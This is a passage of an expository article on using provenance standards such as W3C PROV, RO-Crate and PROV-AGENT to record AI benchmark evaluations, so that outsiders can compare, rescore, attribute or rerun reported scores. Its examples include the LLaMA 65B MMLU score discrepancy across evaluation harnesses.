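# Provenance records for AI capability evaluations: can outsiders reinterpret a reported score?

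## What a provenance record is, and what goes into an evaluation score

A provenance record is a structured account of what went into a result, which steps produced it, and who carried them out. Scientists already attach such records to datasets and computations, for instance in RO-Crate packages, which bundle files with a machine-readable description of them. An AI model's evaluation score is also a result. It reports how well the model did on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Whether a provenance record would help people outside the laboratory draw sounder conclusions from a score depends on what the score leaves out.

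The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests many models in one setup, reports a score of 42% for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers from their code and data. The same leaderboard page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, also reports 33% for the model on this benchmark with different software around it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts 45 tasks in the benchmark, so the two scores correspond to 19 and 15 tasks solved.

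To use the 42%, a reader would need to know which version of the model answered, whose servers it ran on, what instructions and tools it had, how many attempts it got, and how much text it could produce before being cut off. The reader would also need to know whether the model could reach the internet, who or what judged the answers, and whether a crashed run counted as a failure. A reader who wants to know what the model could do at its best would also ask how much effort went into getting a good score.

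### PROV's types and relations

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general way of writing such histories. PROV is a family of twelve documents, four of which are full W3C Recommendations, according to Dublin Core's *PROV*. The working group finished that year, and the standards have been stable since.

The central document, W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, whether physical, digital or conceptual: a file, a car, an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or for an entity's existence, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. (In AI, an "agent" is a model that works through a task in a loop, with tools. In PROV the company that ran the test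 is an agent as well.)

Relations connect the three types, and their names are in the past tense because a record describes what has already happened. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains them with a newspaper chart of crime figures. Derek, who works for a chart company, combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart. In simplified notation:

```
used(combining, crime dataset)
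used(combining, list of regions)
wasGeneratedBy(regional figures, combining)
used(drawing, regional figures)
wasGeneratedBy(chart, drawing)
wasAssociatedWith(combining, Derek)
wasAssociatedWith(drawing, Derek)
wasDerivedFrom(chart, crime dataset)
```

A blogger, Betty, suspects a mistake in the chart. She follows the relations back from the chart and finds no error in how the data was combined or the chart was drawn, but the dataset is missing the figures for one zip code. The agency issues a corrected dataset, and Derek draws a new chart from it. A new wasDerivedFrom line lets Betty check that the chart in the article is now based on the corrected figures.

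PROV defines how to write a provenance record but not what the record must include. In W3C's example, the newspaper omits its editorial process and the chart company omits its software, and both records are still acceptable PROV. A laboratory could likewise publish a valid PROV record of an evaluation without mentioning the time limit. Anyone who wants PROV to help readers of AI scores must separately decide what the record has to contain.

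### From model to score

Official guidance on what to record is recent. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST described consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, the provider, all the settings and the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. Interpreting results is outside the document's scope.

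A product name does not identify the exact model used in a run. In PROV's terms, the name and the particular version that answered on a given day are different entities. The route to the model can also affect the score. Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, a programming interface to someone's servers, and several companies may serve the same model if its weights are public. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, put the same questions to several open models through different providers and found that each model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers off below the length they advertised, and others returned empty responses. The reseller OpenRouter failed to pass the correct reasoning-effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort. Readers need to know the setting that reached the model,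 but an evaluator could have recorded "high effort" in good faith and been wrong.

A score also depends on the benchmark, and people run different versions of a benchmark under the same name. Hardy and colleagues point out that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses only a subset of the original tasks for four of its nine benchmarks. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it left out 23 of the 500 problems because of trouble with the infrastructure.

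The prompt template then turns each task into the text the model receives. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries handle GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Temperature, in the last column, controls how random the model's word choices are.

| Library | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step; no fixed answer format | None | 0.0 (models behind an API) |
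| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step; end with a line in a fixed format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as one of the four letters | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with a line in a fixed format | A generic one-line message | 0.5 |

Across different prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%, but repeated runs with nothing changed varied about as much. One pass over 198 questions at a success rate of 77% has a standard error of 3 points, so chance alone could explain the spread.

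For a multiple-choice question, the prompt is nearly the whole setup. A task that takes many steps on a computer also needs a scaffold, the code around a model that builds its prompts, gives it tools and determines when the model stops. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, is a scaffold. An evaluation harness is the software that runs the tasks, records the outputs and grades them.

Writers use "scaffold" and "harness" inconsistently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, though it notes that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. Hardy and colleagues note that the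 current literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. A useful test is whether the code would still be needed if nobody were running an evaluation. A programmer who asks Claude Code to fix a bug needs the scaffold but not a grader.

The two can also be separated in practice. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built one evaluation harness and ran different scaffolds inside it, which is why one model has two scores, 42% and 33%. The boundary is not always clear, though. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that some benchmarks ship with their own scaffold and some model providers build tool handling into their APIs. The text the model received may then have come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider together, and reconstructing it can take a lot of work.

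The rest of the setup consists of the run settings and the environment. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes both for a run of Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string. The evaluators ran every puzzle ten times and allowed 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, with no limit on actions or time. The model worked in an isolated Linux container with a command line and Python, and its instructions mentioned cybersecurity tasks but not an evaluation. It could submit as many answers as it liked, so "solved" can include attempts that began with a wrong guess, which a test with a single submission would have counted as failures.

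Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and budget, and evaluators seldom find the right combination at the first attempt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while too much on the questions that produce the final score makes it look stronger, because the prompts come to fit those particular questions. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to tune on 70 to 80% of the items, as a rule of thumb, and report results only on the rest.

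It also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded. I think a record of only the final run would be badly incomplete. Two laboratories could publish identical accounts of their final runs, one after an afternoon of prompting and the other after a month, and a reader could not tell which had come closer to the model's limit.

The run produces a transcript for each task, which is a step-by-step log of what the model received, wrote and did. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the task. For example, a model may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

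A grader then marks the transcript or the outcome. The grader may be a set of software tests, a text-matching rule, a person, or a second language model with a written rubric. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the model's submission, because brittle matching rules and inconsistent model judges can give misleading marks to clear behaviour. In a flight-booking test described by Anthropic, the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

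Aggregation is the last step, and it can change the score as much as any earlier step. A model that succeeds in 75% of its trials on every task has an average score of 75%. With three trials, its pass@k score (the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds) is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and its pass^k score (the chance that all k succeed) is 0.75³, or 42%. Another model that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the others scores 75% on all three measures. Converting one kind of score into another therefore requires the result of every trial on every task, not just the headline figure.

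All these pieces fit PROV's types. The model version, prompts, scaffold, transcripts and marks are entities. Running, grading and averaging are activities. The evaluator and the model's provider are agents.

### Four uses of a record

Reinterpreting a reported result means using its record to reach a different or better-bounded conclusion. An outsider might compare two scores, rescore saved outputs, attribute a difference to a cause, or rerun the test. These uses require quite different things from the record.

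To compare two scores, a reader needs a description of both runs in the same terms, and the number of tasks and trials to estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. The reader does not need transcripts, and the settings need not all match. The International Network holds that grading should always be the same for both models, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. It also helps to know who ran the test. The shared data format *Every Eval Ever* (2026) has a field that records whether a result is first-party (from the model's developer) or third-party (from someone else), since developers and outside evaluators may have different incentives.

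Rescoring requires the saved outputs, the tasks, the reference answers and the original grading rule. It doesn't require access to the model, so it is inexpensive and can be done by people to whom the developer would never give access to its systems. For a multiple-choice test, the only outputs needed are the model's written answers. If the grader inspected a database or a folder of files, someone must also have saved its final state. Rescoring can correct a mark but cannot show what the model would have done with a clearer prompt or twice the budget.

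Attributing a score to a particular cause is harder, and recording more inputs is not enough by itself. PROV-DM gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. W3C sets no conditions for when a derivation holds, so a wasDerivedFrom line is an assertion by whoever wrote the record. If two runs differed in scaffold, temperature and provider, an accurate record of all three differences would not show which of them changed the score. To find out, an outsider needs runs that differ in only one respect, or transcripts that show the cause, such as a missing tool producing the same error in every failed attempt.

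Credit may also belong to a combination. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well rankings would survive a change of conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold came out between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Adding tasks does little for the models' figure, because as the number of tasks grows without limit it approaches

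$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances were equal, a benchmark with two scaffolds could never get above 0.67. Six of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have two scaffolds, and the other three have three. Even complete records of those runs would often not provide enough evidence to attribute a difference in scores to the model.

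Rerunning the test has the most requirements. The same model version must still be available, and the code at the right commit, the environment, the tasks and the grader must all work. It also costs money; Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. A rerun can't be expected to reproduce the score exactly, since a model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. A second score a few points away from the first may be a successful replication, and a reader needs the number of tasks and trials behind each score to judge whether it is.

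## Packages for scientific workflows, and their extension to AI agents

PROV describes how something came about but does not package anything. An evaluator could publish a flawless PROV account of a benchmark run while keeping every transcript on a private server. RO-Crate provides the package, and the description inside it may include PROV or omit it. A table in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) lists packaging as a feature of RO-Crate but not of PROV.

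Anyone rescoring a result is likely to need both: the saved answers, and a note of which model version wrote them.

### Plans, roles, versions and bundles

Beyond its three basic types, PROV has several features that an evaluation record would need, including the plan, an entity that represents the steps somebody intended to take. In W3C's example, two agents are responsible for a workflow run, an operator who logged in through a web application and a designer whose workflow file is the plan. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) explains that workflow researchers call the plan "prospective" provenance and the account of what happened "retrospective" provenance.

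Suppose an evaluator planned ten attempts per task, but the transcripts show only seven on the hardest tasks. A reader needs the plan to notice that three attempts are missing and ask what happened to them, because seven would otherwise look intentional. W3C sets no rules for the form of a plan, which could be code or a paragraph of English, so software cannot always compare it with the transcripts. If the evaluator changes the scoring rule halfway through the evaluation, the record can also show the new plan as a revision of the old one.

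A role is the function that an entity or agent had in one activity. In W3C's example, a spreadsheet cell has the role of divisor in a division operation. Evaluations need roles because the same model or company often has more than one. One language model may be both the system under test and the grader, and one company may have trained the model, hosted it and run the test.

For versions, PROV has two relations. An entity is a specialization of another if it shares all the aspects of the more general one and adds some of its own. The BBC news home page of 23 March 2012 is a specialization of the BBC news home page. Two entities are alternates if they present aspects of the same thing, like the desktop and mobile versions of one news story. For an invented product called Model X, with two dated snapshots, the statements would be:

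```
specializationOf(model-x-march, model-x)
specializationOf(model-x-august, model-x)
alternateOf(model-x-march, model-x-august)
```

The last line is redundant because software can derive it from the first two statements. Under PROV's inference rules, every specialization is also an alternate, and the alternate relation is symmetric and transitive.

A specialization shares all the aspects of the general entity, so an evaluator who records "scored 42%" as an attribute of Model X implies that the March and August snapshots both scored 42%. The score belongs with the snapshot that was tested, or better, with the run. The alternate relation, which W3C calls "necessarily very general", means only that two entities have something in common, not that they behave alike. The same open model on two companies' servers would count as a pair of alternates, and Epoch AI's tests found that such pairs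 can get different scores.

The last feature is the bundle, a named set of PROV statements that is itself an entity and can therefore have its own provenance. In W3C's example, Bob observes the creation of a report and records it half an hour later. The next day, Alice observes the creation of a second report and its derivation from the first. Each account is a bundle with an author and a time. A program later merges them into a third bundle, which is attributed to the program and derived from the other two.

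If a score is disputed, the developer could publish one bundle about the run, and an outside group could publish another about its regrading. Readers could then see who asserted what, and whether the developer wrote its account on the day of the run or after critics had raised questions. However, they would have to look for contradictions themselves. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) sets out the rules for checking PROV records, which have software check each bundle separately. A document can therefore be valid even if two of its bundles name different models as the one that took the test.

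### What a missing statement means

If a PROV record mentions one run of a benchmark, there may still have been others. Logicians call this an open-world reading, meaning that a statement's absence leaves the matter undecided. Klyne (2012), a member of the group that wrote PROV, concluded from this in an email to the others that someone who has only the provenance, and does not assume it is complete, may find some violations of PROV's rules but can't be sure of having found them all.

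W3C's example of a collection in PROV lists three members, and W3C comments that the collection may have others. The relation hadMember links a collection to one member and cannot record that the list is complete. An evaluator whose record lists three runs could therefore have run thirty without contradicting it. The evaluator could add a custom field for the total, but PROV doesn't define what custom fields mean, so readers would need an agreement about how to interpret it.

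PROV has a type for an empty collection, so an evaluator who discarded no runs could create a collection called "discarded runs" and declare it empty. Someone could later prove that claim false, whereas a record that leaves out discarded runs makes no claim about them.

Missing details are just as hard to interpret. De Nies does not assume that an entity's listed attributes are complete, and allows an activity to lack start and end times because these may be unknown. A dash in a PROV statement often stands for something that exists but that the writer has not identified, such as the agent who followed a plan, but in some positions it means that there was no such thing.

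There is also a less obvious reason for a blank. In W3C's *Semantics of the PROV Data Model* (2013), which restates PROV in formal logic, an entity's attributes must hold for the thing it describes throughout the events in which the entity takes part. In symbols, if $e$ is the entity, $T$ the thing it describes and $a$ an attribute, then for every event $v$ involving $e$

$$\text{value}(e, a) \subseteq \text{value}(T, a, v)$$

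If an attribute of the thing has the value 1 at one event and 2 at another, no single value satisfies the condition at both, so the entity's entry for that attribute must be empty. For example, if a provider changes its hidden instructions to a model halfway through a test, a record with one entity for the model must leave the instructions blank, even if the evaluator knows both versions. A reader who sees the blank can't tell whether the instructions changed or the evaluator never knew them. To record the change, the evaluator needs two entities, one for each period.

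Software that checks a PROV record for validity won't settle such questions, because it tests only whether the record's statements are consistent with each other. It would flag a record in which a grader used a transcript before the transcript existed, or in which one identifier stood for both a file and a process, but it would accept a false history with its events in a sensible order.

### The RO-Crate metadata file

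*Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (Soiland-Reyes, Sefton and colleagues, 2021) introduces the format with an imaginary paper on proteins, based on an experiment on mice. The researchers have sequence files, analysis code, results and statistical summaries. They could put everything in a zip file, but it would not include a description of what each item was for, and a program could not determine which script produced which table.

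A crate is a folder with an extra file called `ro-crate-metadata.json`. *RO-Crate Metadata Specification 1.2* describes the file's contents as a flat list of entities that refer to each other by identifier. Sefton, Ó Carragáin and colleagues published that version in June 2025, and the documentation for version 1.3, in *Root Data Entity*, keeps the same file name. In the specification's example, the first entry describes the metadata file itself and points to the entry for the folder. The remaining entries are either data entities, which are files and folders, or contextual entities, such as a person, an organisation or a licence, which appear in the crate only as descriptions.

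Leo and colleagues illustrate how a crate records a computation with a user called John Doe, who extracts the first ten lines of a text file with the Unix command `head` and then sorts them with `sort`. Slightly simplified, the two entries for his actions are:

```
{"@id": "#run-head", "@type": "CreateAction",
 "agent": {"@id": "#john-doe"}, "instrument": {"@id": "#head"},
 "object": {"@id": "lines.txt"}, "result": {"@id": "selection.txt"}}

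{"@id": "#run-sort", "@type": "CreateAction",
 "agent": {"@id": "#john-doe"}, "instrument": {"@id": "#sort"},
 "object": {"@id": "selection.txt"}, "result": {"@id": "sorted_selection.txt"}}
```

The file `selection.txt` appears as the result of one action and the object of the next, so a program can work out the order of the steps even though nobody wrote it down.

RO-Crate takes these terms from Schema.org, a general vocabulary for describing things on the web, and Leo and colleagues map them to PROV. An action corresponds to a PROV activity. "Object" exactly matches PROV's "used", and "result" is close to the inverse of "wasGeneratedBy". Other terms match less well. In a crate, the program is the instrument of the action, but in PROV it might be a software agent, a plan or just an entity, depending on how the writer sees it. Two people translating the same crate could therefore produce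 different PROV records.

A crate's metadata can point to a file stored elsewhere, including at an address that requires a login, which helps when the file is very large or confidential. An evaluator could publish a crate that lists every transcript without making any of them available. Readers would at least know that the transcripts existed and whom to ask for them.

RO-Crate requires little beyond a name, a description, a publication date and a licence in the entry for the folder. Like PROV, it leaves the rest to the writer, so a crate that contains a single number, with no account of how anyone arrived at it, is still valid.

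### Three levels of detail

Communities add requirements to RO-Crate through profiles, which are agreed lists of what a given kind of crate must or should contain. Workflow Run RO-Crate is a set of three profiles for computations. Its designers began with eleven questions that a record should help users answer. They found that no single profile suited everyone, because some users wanted every step recorded while others only wanted to know whether the whole run had succeeded and what it produced.

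| Profile | What the crate describes | Software that writes it, in Leo and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | One or more programs that ran, with their inputs and outputs. No formal workflow is necessary. | None listed separately; the other profiles include it |
| Workflow Run Crate | The run of a predefined workflow as a single action, with its inputs, outputs and settings | Galaxy, COMPSs, WfExS, Sapporo, Autosubmit |
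| Provenance Run Crate | The same run broken down into individual tool executions, with the intermediate files and the path of each setting to the tool that used it | StreamFlow, and the converter runcrate |

One of the team's examples, a workflow that marks cancer in magnified images of prostate tissue, shows how a Workflow Run Crate differs from a Provenance Run Crate. The workflow runs a coarse search for tissue, then a finer search within the areas found, then a search for tumours. The setting `tissue-high-level`, which was set to 4, controls the resolution of the finer search. A Workflow Run Crate would include the setting and its value. The Provenance Run Crate also links the setting to the tool and step where it took effect, so a reader doesn't have to work that out from the code. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent link would show whether a token limit applied to each reply or to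 the whole attempt.

An evaluation packaged at the middle level could be a single action that takes in a benchmark and a model and produces a score. Readers could then look up the settings, but they could find the task on which the grader went wrong only if the evaluator included the transcripts among the outputs.

More detailed records also take more work to produce. An earlier format, CWLProv, required a record of every task execution, and only one program supported it when Leo and colleagues wrote their paper. They suspect that this requirement was a main reason. Six workflow systems adopted their own profiles, which keep required fields to a minimum. Leo and colleagues also checked their converter's output against a list of 20 kinds of information that earlier work had identified as useful, such as software versions, hardware and the reasons for choosing the settings. The output's structured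 metadata covered nine of them fully and four partly, compared with three fully and five partly for CWLProv's.

Seven kinds of information were therefore still missing or unstructured in the most detailed profile, and individual systems leave out more. Sapporo lists input and output files but doesn't link them to the workflow's named inputs and outputs. Autosubmit, which climate researchers use, records the location of a project's code but doesn't include the code itself, which only people with the right permissions can open. COMPSs builds its workflow while the program runs, so there is no plan to record beforehand, and the crate points to the program's starting file instead. Similarly, an AI agent that chooses each command after reading the result of the last one has no list of steps to record beforehand.

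### Other people's use of the packages

In Britain, people use crates written by others to decide whether a computation may go ahead. Hospitals and research bodies keep sensitive health data in trusted research environments, which are secure systems where researchers can analyse data but not freely remove it. Under a profile called Five Safes RO-Crate, a researcher submits a crate that requests a run of a previously approved workflow. The environment's staff and software check the request against the dataset's rules, approve it, run the workflow and inspect the results for anything confidential. By the end, the crate also meets the Workflow Run profile and is safe to publish.

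The crate contains the information reviewers need to decide on access, and it records their decisions for the public. Leo and colleagues describe an initial implementation built on WfExS. Because the reviewers are not drawing a new conclusion from someone else's finished result, this is evidence that outsiders can act on a crate but only indirect evidence that they can reinterpret one.

Rerunning is a more demanding test. Leo and colleagues ran the prostate workflow in two systems, cwltool and StreamFlow, and obtained two crates with nearly the same description of the computation. Their tool, runcrate, then re-executed both crates automatically and successfully. However, the test covered a single workflow, and the people who reran it had designed the format and written the tool, so the result doesn't show how often an outsider would succeed with a crate a few years old.

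The rerun could easily have failed. The image format requires a main file and an accompanying folder with the same name, but both systems had renamed the image files with long strings computed from their contents, to avoid clashes. The rerun worked because the crates had kept the original names in a separate field, and this case led the team to recommend that field to everyone. Specifying container images in the workflow also helped, since these are frozen copies of the software environment each tool needs. Leo and colleagues conclude that the profiles can support reproducibility but cannot ensure it.

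The workflow was also an easier case than an evaluation of a frontier model. The original StreamFlow run took about 14 seconds, and the image-analysis models were part of the workflow. A frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers, so a container image can't include it.

A second example from the same team is closer to AI evaluation. It packages a pipeline that prepares images of prostate tissue, trains a model to detect cancer cells, and measures the model's accuracy on a separate test set. The crate lists the test settings, the test data and the model's predictions, which are the main things an outsider would want for rescoring. It also contains files in an extension of PROV that record details such as how the researchers divided the images between training and testing. At least one published crate therefore contains PROV and describes the evaluation of a model. The model is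 a small image classifier, and Leo and colleagues use the crate to demonstrate the format, without disputing or revising the accuracy figure.

### yProv4ML and the recording of training runs

yProv4ML is a software library that researchers add to their own code to record how they trained a model. Padovani and colleagues designed it to resemble MLflow, a popular tool for logging experiments, and it writes its records in PROV. It collects three kinds of information. Artifacts are files, such as source code and saved copies of the model. Parameters are values that the program records once, such as the learning rate. Metrics are values that change as training proceeds, such as the model's error and the power the processors draw. An experiment contains several runs, and each run has stages for training, validation and testing, to which users can add their own.

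The library can also package the folder of artifacts as an RO-Crate, with PROV recording the history. Metrics can make a PROV file unwieldy, so the library's latest version stores them separately in formats meant for numerical data. In one test, this reduced a 39.8-megabyte file to 2.7 or 2.4 megabytes, depending on the format. Padovani and colleagues report reductions of 90% or more for uncompressed files, but ordinary compression had already brought the original down to 8.7 megabytes, so the reduction relative to the zipped file was about 70%.

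The library treats every logged item as an output of the run unless the user marks it as an input, which could mislead readers. If a researcher forgets to mark the learning rate, the published PROV record will be valid but will wrongly list the learning rate as an output of training.

Working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Padovani and colleagues used yProv4ML on the Frontier supercomputer to plan the training of a model for satellite images of the atmosphere. They compared two architectures at four sizes, from 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 8 to 128 processors. For each combination, they multiplied the model's final error by the energy consumed and looked for the lowest product. Some combinations have no result because their runs exceeded a two-hour limit.

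This example uses provenance to compare models, but the people comparing them had made the records themselves and wanted to know which model to train next. They did not need to ask whether someone else's prompt or grader had distorted a score. The library's testing stage could hold a benchmark result, but nothing in the design would ensure that two laboratories described their tests in the same terms. Rerunning an experiment from a single shared file is also still a goal, which Padovani and colleagues describe as "not yet achievable".

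### PROV-AGENT's record of prompts, responses and tool calls

A list of the steps an AI agent took leaves out much of what a reader would want to know. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a review of systems in which models help direct scientific computations, Alnasir (2026) points out that a record of task B following task A does not explain why the system chose B over C. Alnasir argues that to explain the choice, the record needs at least the model version, the model's input, the rule or threshold that turned its output into a decision, and the resulting path.

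*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for an AI agent, a tool execution, a call to a language model, a prompt and a response. The AI agent is a kind of PROV agent. The model is a separate item with its name, provider, temperature and other settings. This separation is useful for evaluations because the same model can work inside many agents.

Programmers record this information by adding one line above each tool's code and putting a wrapper around the model. The wrapper saves each prompt and response along with the model's settings. The underlying software, Flowcept, stores these records with records of ordinary computing tasks, including where each task ran and how much processing power it used.

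Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow for 3D-printing metal parts. The printer builds a part in layers. After each layer, sensors report on its state, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible control decisions for the next layer, and an analysis program scores them. An AI agent then consults OpenAI's GPT-4o and chooses one. Every choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the part. The main statements for the second layer, in simplified notation, are:

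```
used(tool call 2, scores 2)
used(tool call 2, physics prediction 2)
used(tool call 2, decision 1)
wasInformedBy(tool call 2, model call 2)
used(model call 2, prompt 2)
used(model call 2, GPT-4o)
wasGeneratedBy(response 2, model call 2)
wasGeneratedBy(decision 2, tool call 2)
```

Souza and colleagues give five example queries. The first traces everything behind a decision, back to the original sensor data and the experiment's settings. Another collects the options and scores the agent had at layer 2, its decision, and the reasoning in the model's response. A third retrieves the exact prompt and response behind a surprising decision, which a user did in the demonstration by typing a question into a chat window. A fourth follows a decision forward through the later layers, and the last traces faulty data back to its origin and forward to everything it affected.

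The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulations was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the real one. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It shows that a user can ask these questions and get linked records back, but it doesn't measure whether people find more errors this way than by reading an ordinary log. The first implementation records only a name and an identifier for the agent. The design also allows for recording the version of the agent's code and tools, which an outsider would need to tell one scaffold from another.

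The query about reasoning also cannot establish why the agent made a decision. It retrieves the text that the model wrote before the agent acted, but more provenance would not show whether that text gives the real cause. The link from the response to the decision is also imprecise, because wasInformedBy in PROV means that one activity used something the other had produced, without specifying what. To find out whether a particular sentence in the prompt changed the decision, someone would have to run the model again without it.

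Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT to trace errors inside one workflow, and like yProv4ML it was not meant for comparing capability scores. It could store most of an evaluation transcript, but it has no specific types for a benchmark, a grader or a numbered attempt. An evaluator would have to record these under general types such as "task" and "domain data", and two laboratories might use "score" for different things, such as the result of a single attempt and the best of five. Formats made for evaluations, such as Every Eval Ever, try to define such terms in advance.

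## LLaMA 65B on MMLU: two scores from two implementations of one test

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its four tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 48.8 there, about 15 points below its published score of 63.7.

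Users complained, and one of them, in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, blamed a fault in how the leaderboard's software split text into tokens. The user gave the commit hash of the code in use and expected a later version to add about five points on average for LLaMA-based models.

*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports Hugging Face's own inquiry. The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted the code released by MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. Hugging Face found a third implementation in HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness, and tested eight models with all three.

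### One question, marked three ways

Hugging Face's example comes from the questions on US foreign policy: "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The correct answer, A, is that it damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism. Answer D is that it reduced global use of the dollar.

| | Original Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
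|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the topic | Yes | Yes, with an extra space | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| How the code finds the model's answer | Most probable of the four letters | Whatever the model writes next | Most probable of the four complete answers |
| LLaMA 65B's score | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |

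(Hugging Face's text gives 63.7 as the original code's score, though its table has 63.6. Nothing turns on the tenth of a point.)

All three implementations put five solved examples before the question and ended the prompt with "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original code took the most probable of A, B, C and D. HELM took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary and checked whether it was the right letter. If the correct answer was A, and the model's most probable token was "It" followed by "A", the original code would mark the question right and HELM would mark it wrong. The solved examples make such cases less likely because they show the model that a letter should come next.

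EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, meaning the letter followed by the text. For an answer made of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, it added up the logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Not counting the letter labels, answer A has twelve words and answer D has eight. If a model gave every word a probability of one half, D would be 2⁴ = 16 times as probable as A just because it is shorter. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens reduces this bias, but this step is optional, so an evaluator has to record whether the code does it.

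The choice of code also changed which model scored higher. LLaMA 65B beat another open model, Falcon 40B, by 6.6 points in HELM and 7.8 in the original code, but lost to it by 3.9 in EleutherAI's harness. Unlike LLaMA 65B, GPT-NeoX 20B scored higher in EleutherAI's harness (33) than in HELM and the original code (26, about the level of random guessing). Readers therefore couldn't have corrected the leaderboard by adding 15 points to every model's score.

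### The fields that would have explained the gap

Readers could have known from the library's name alone that the two scores were not comparable. *Every Eval Ever* uses LLaMA 65B as a worked example of its format. Both scores stay in the database as valid records, and the field for the evaluation library shows how they differ. To learn why the scores differed, a reader would also have needed the full prompt as the model received it and the rule for picking out the answer.

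The version of the library also matters. After the inquiry, contributors changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all its models. From then on, "LLaMA 65B on MMLU in lm-evaluation-harness" could refer to two quite different scores, and readers could only distinguish them by a version number or commit hash.

These fields still would not have fully explained the gap between the scores. Hugging Face compared whole implementations, so the prompt and the marking rule changed together, and the user in the discussion thread had blamed tokenization. Saved probabilities could have helped separate these causes. Each complete answer began with its letter, so EleutherAI's harness had to compute the letter's probability to get the answer's total. If the harness had saved the letter probabilities, an outsider could have applied the original marking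 rule to the leaderboard's own run. Any remaining gap would have come from something other than the marking rule.

A year later, Stanford CRFM set up an MMLU leaderboard that made this kind of checking easier. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that the leaderboard uses simple, standardized prompts for all models and publishes every raw prompt and prediction.

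### Written answers and unreported settings

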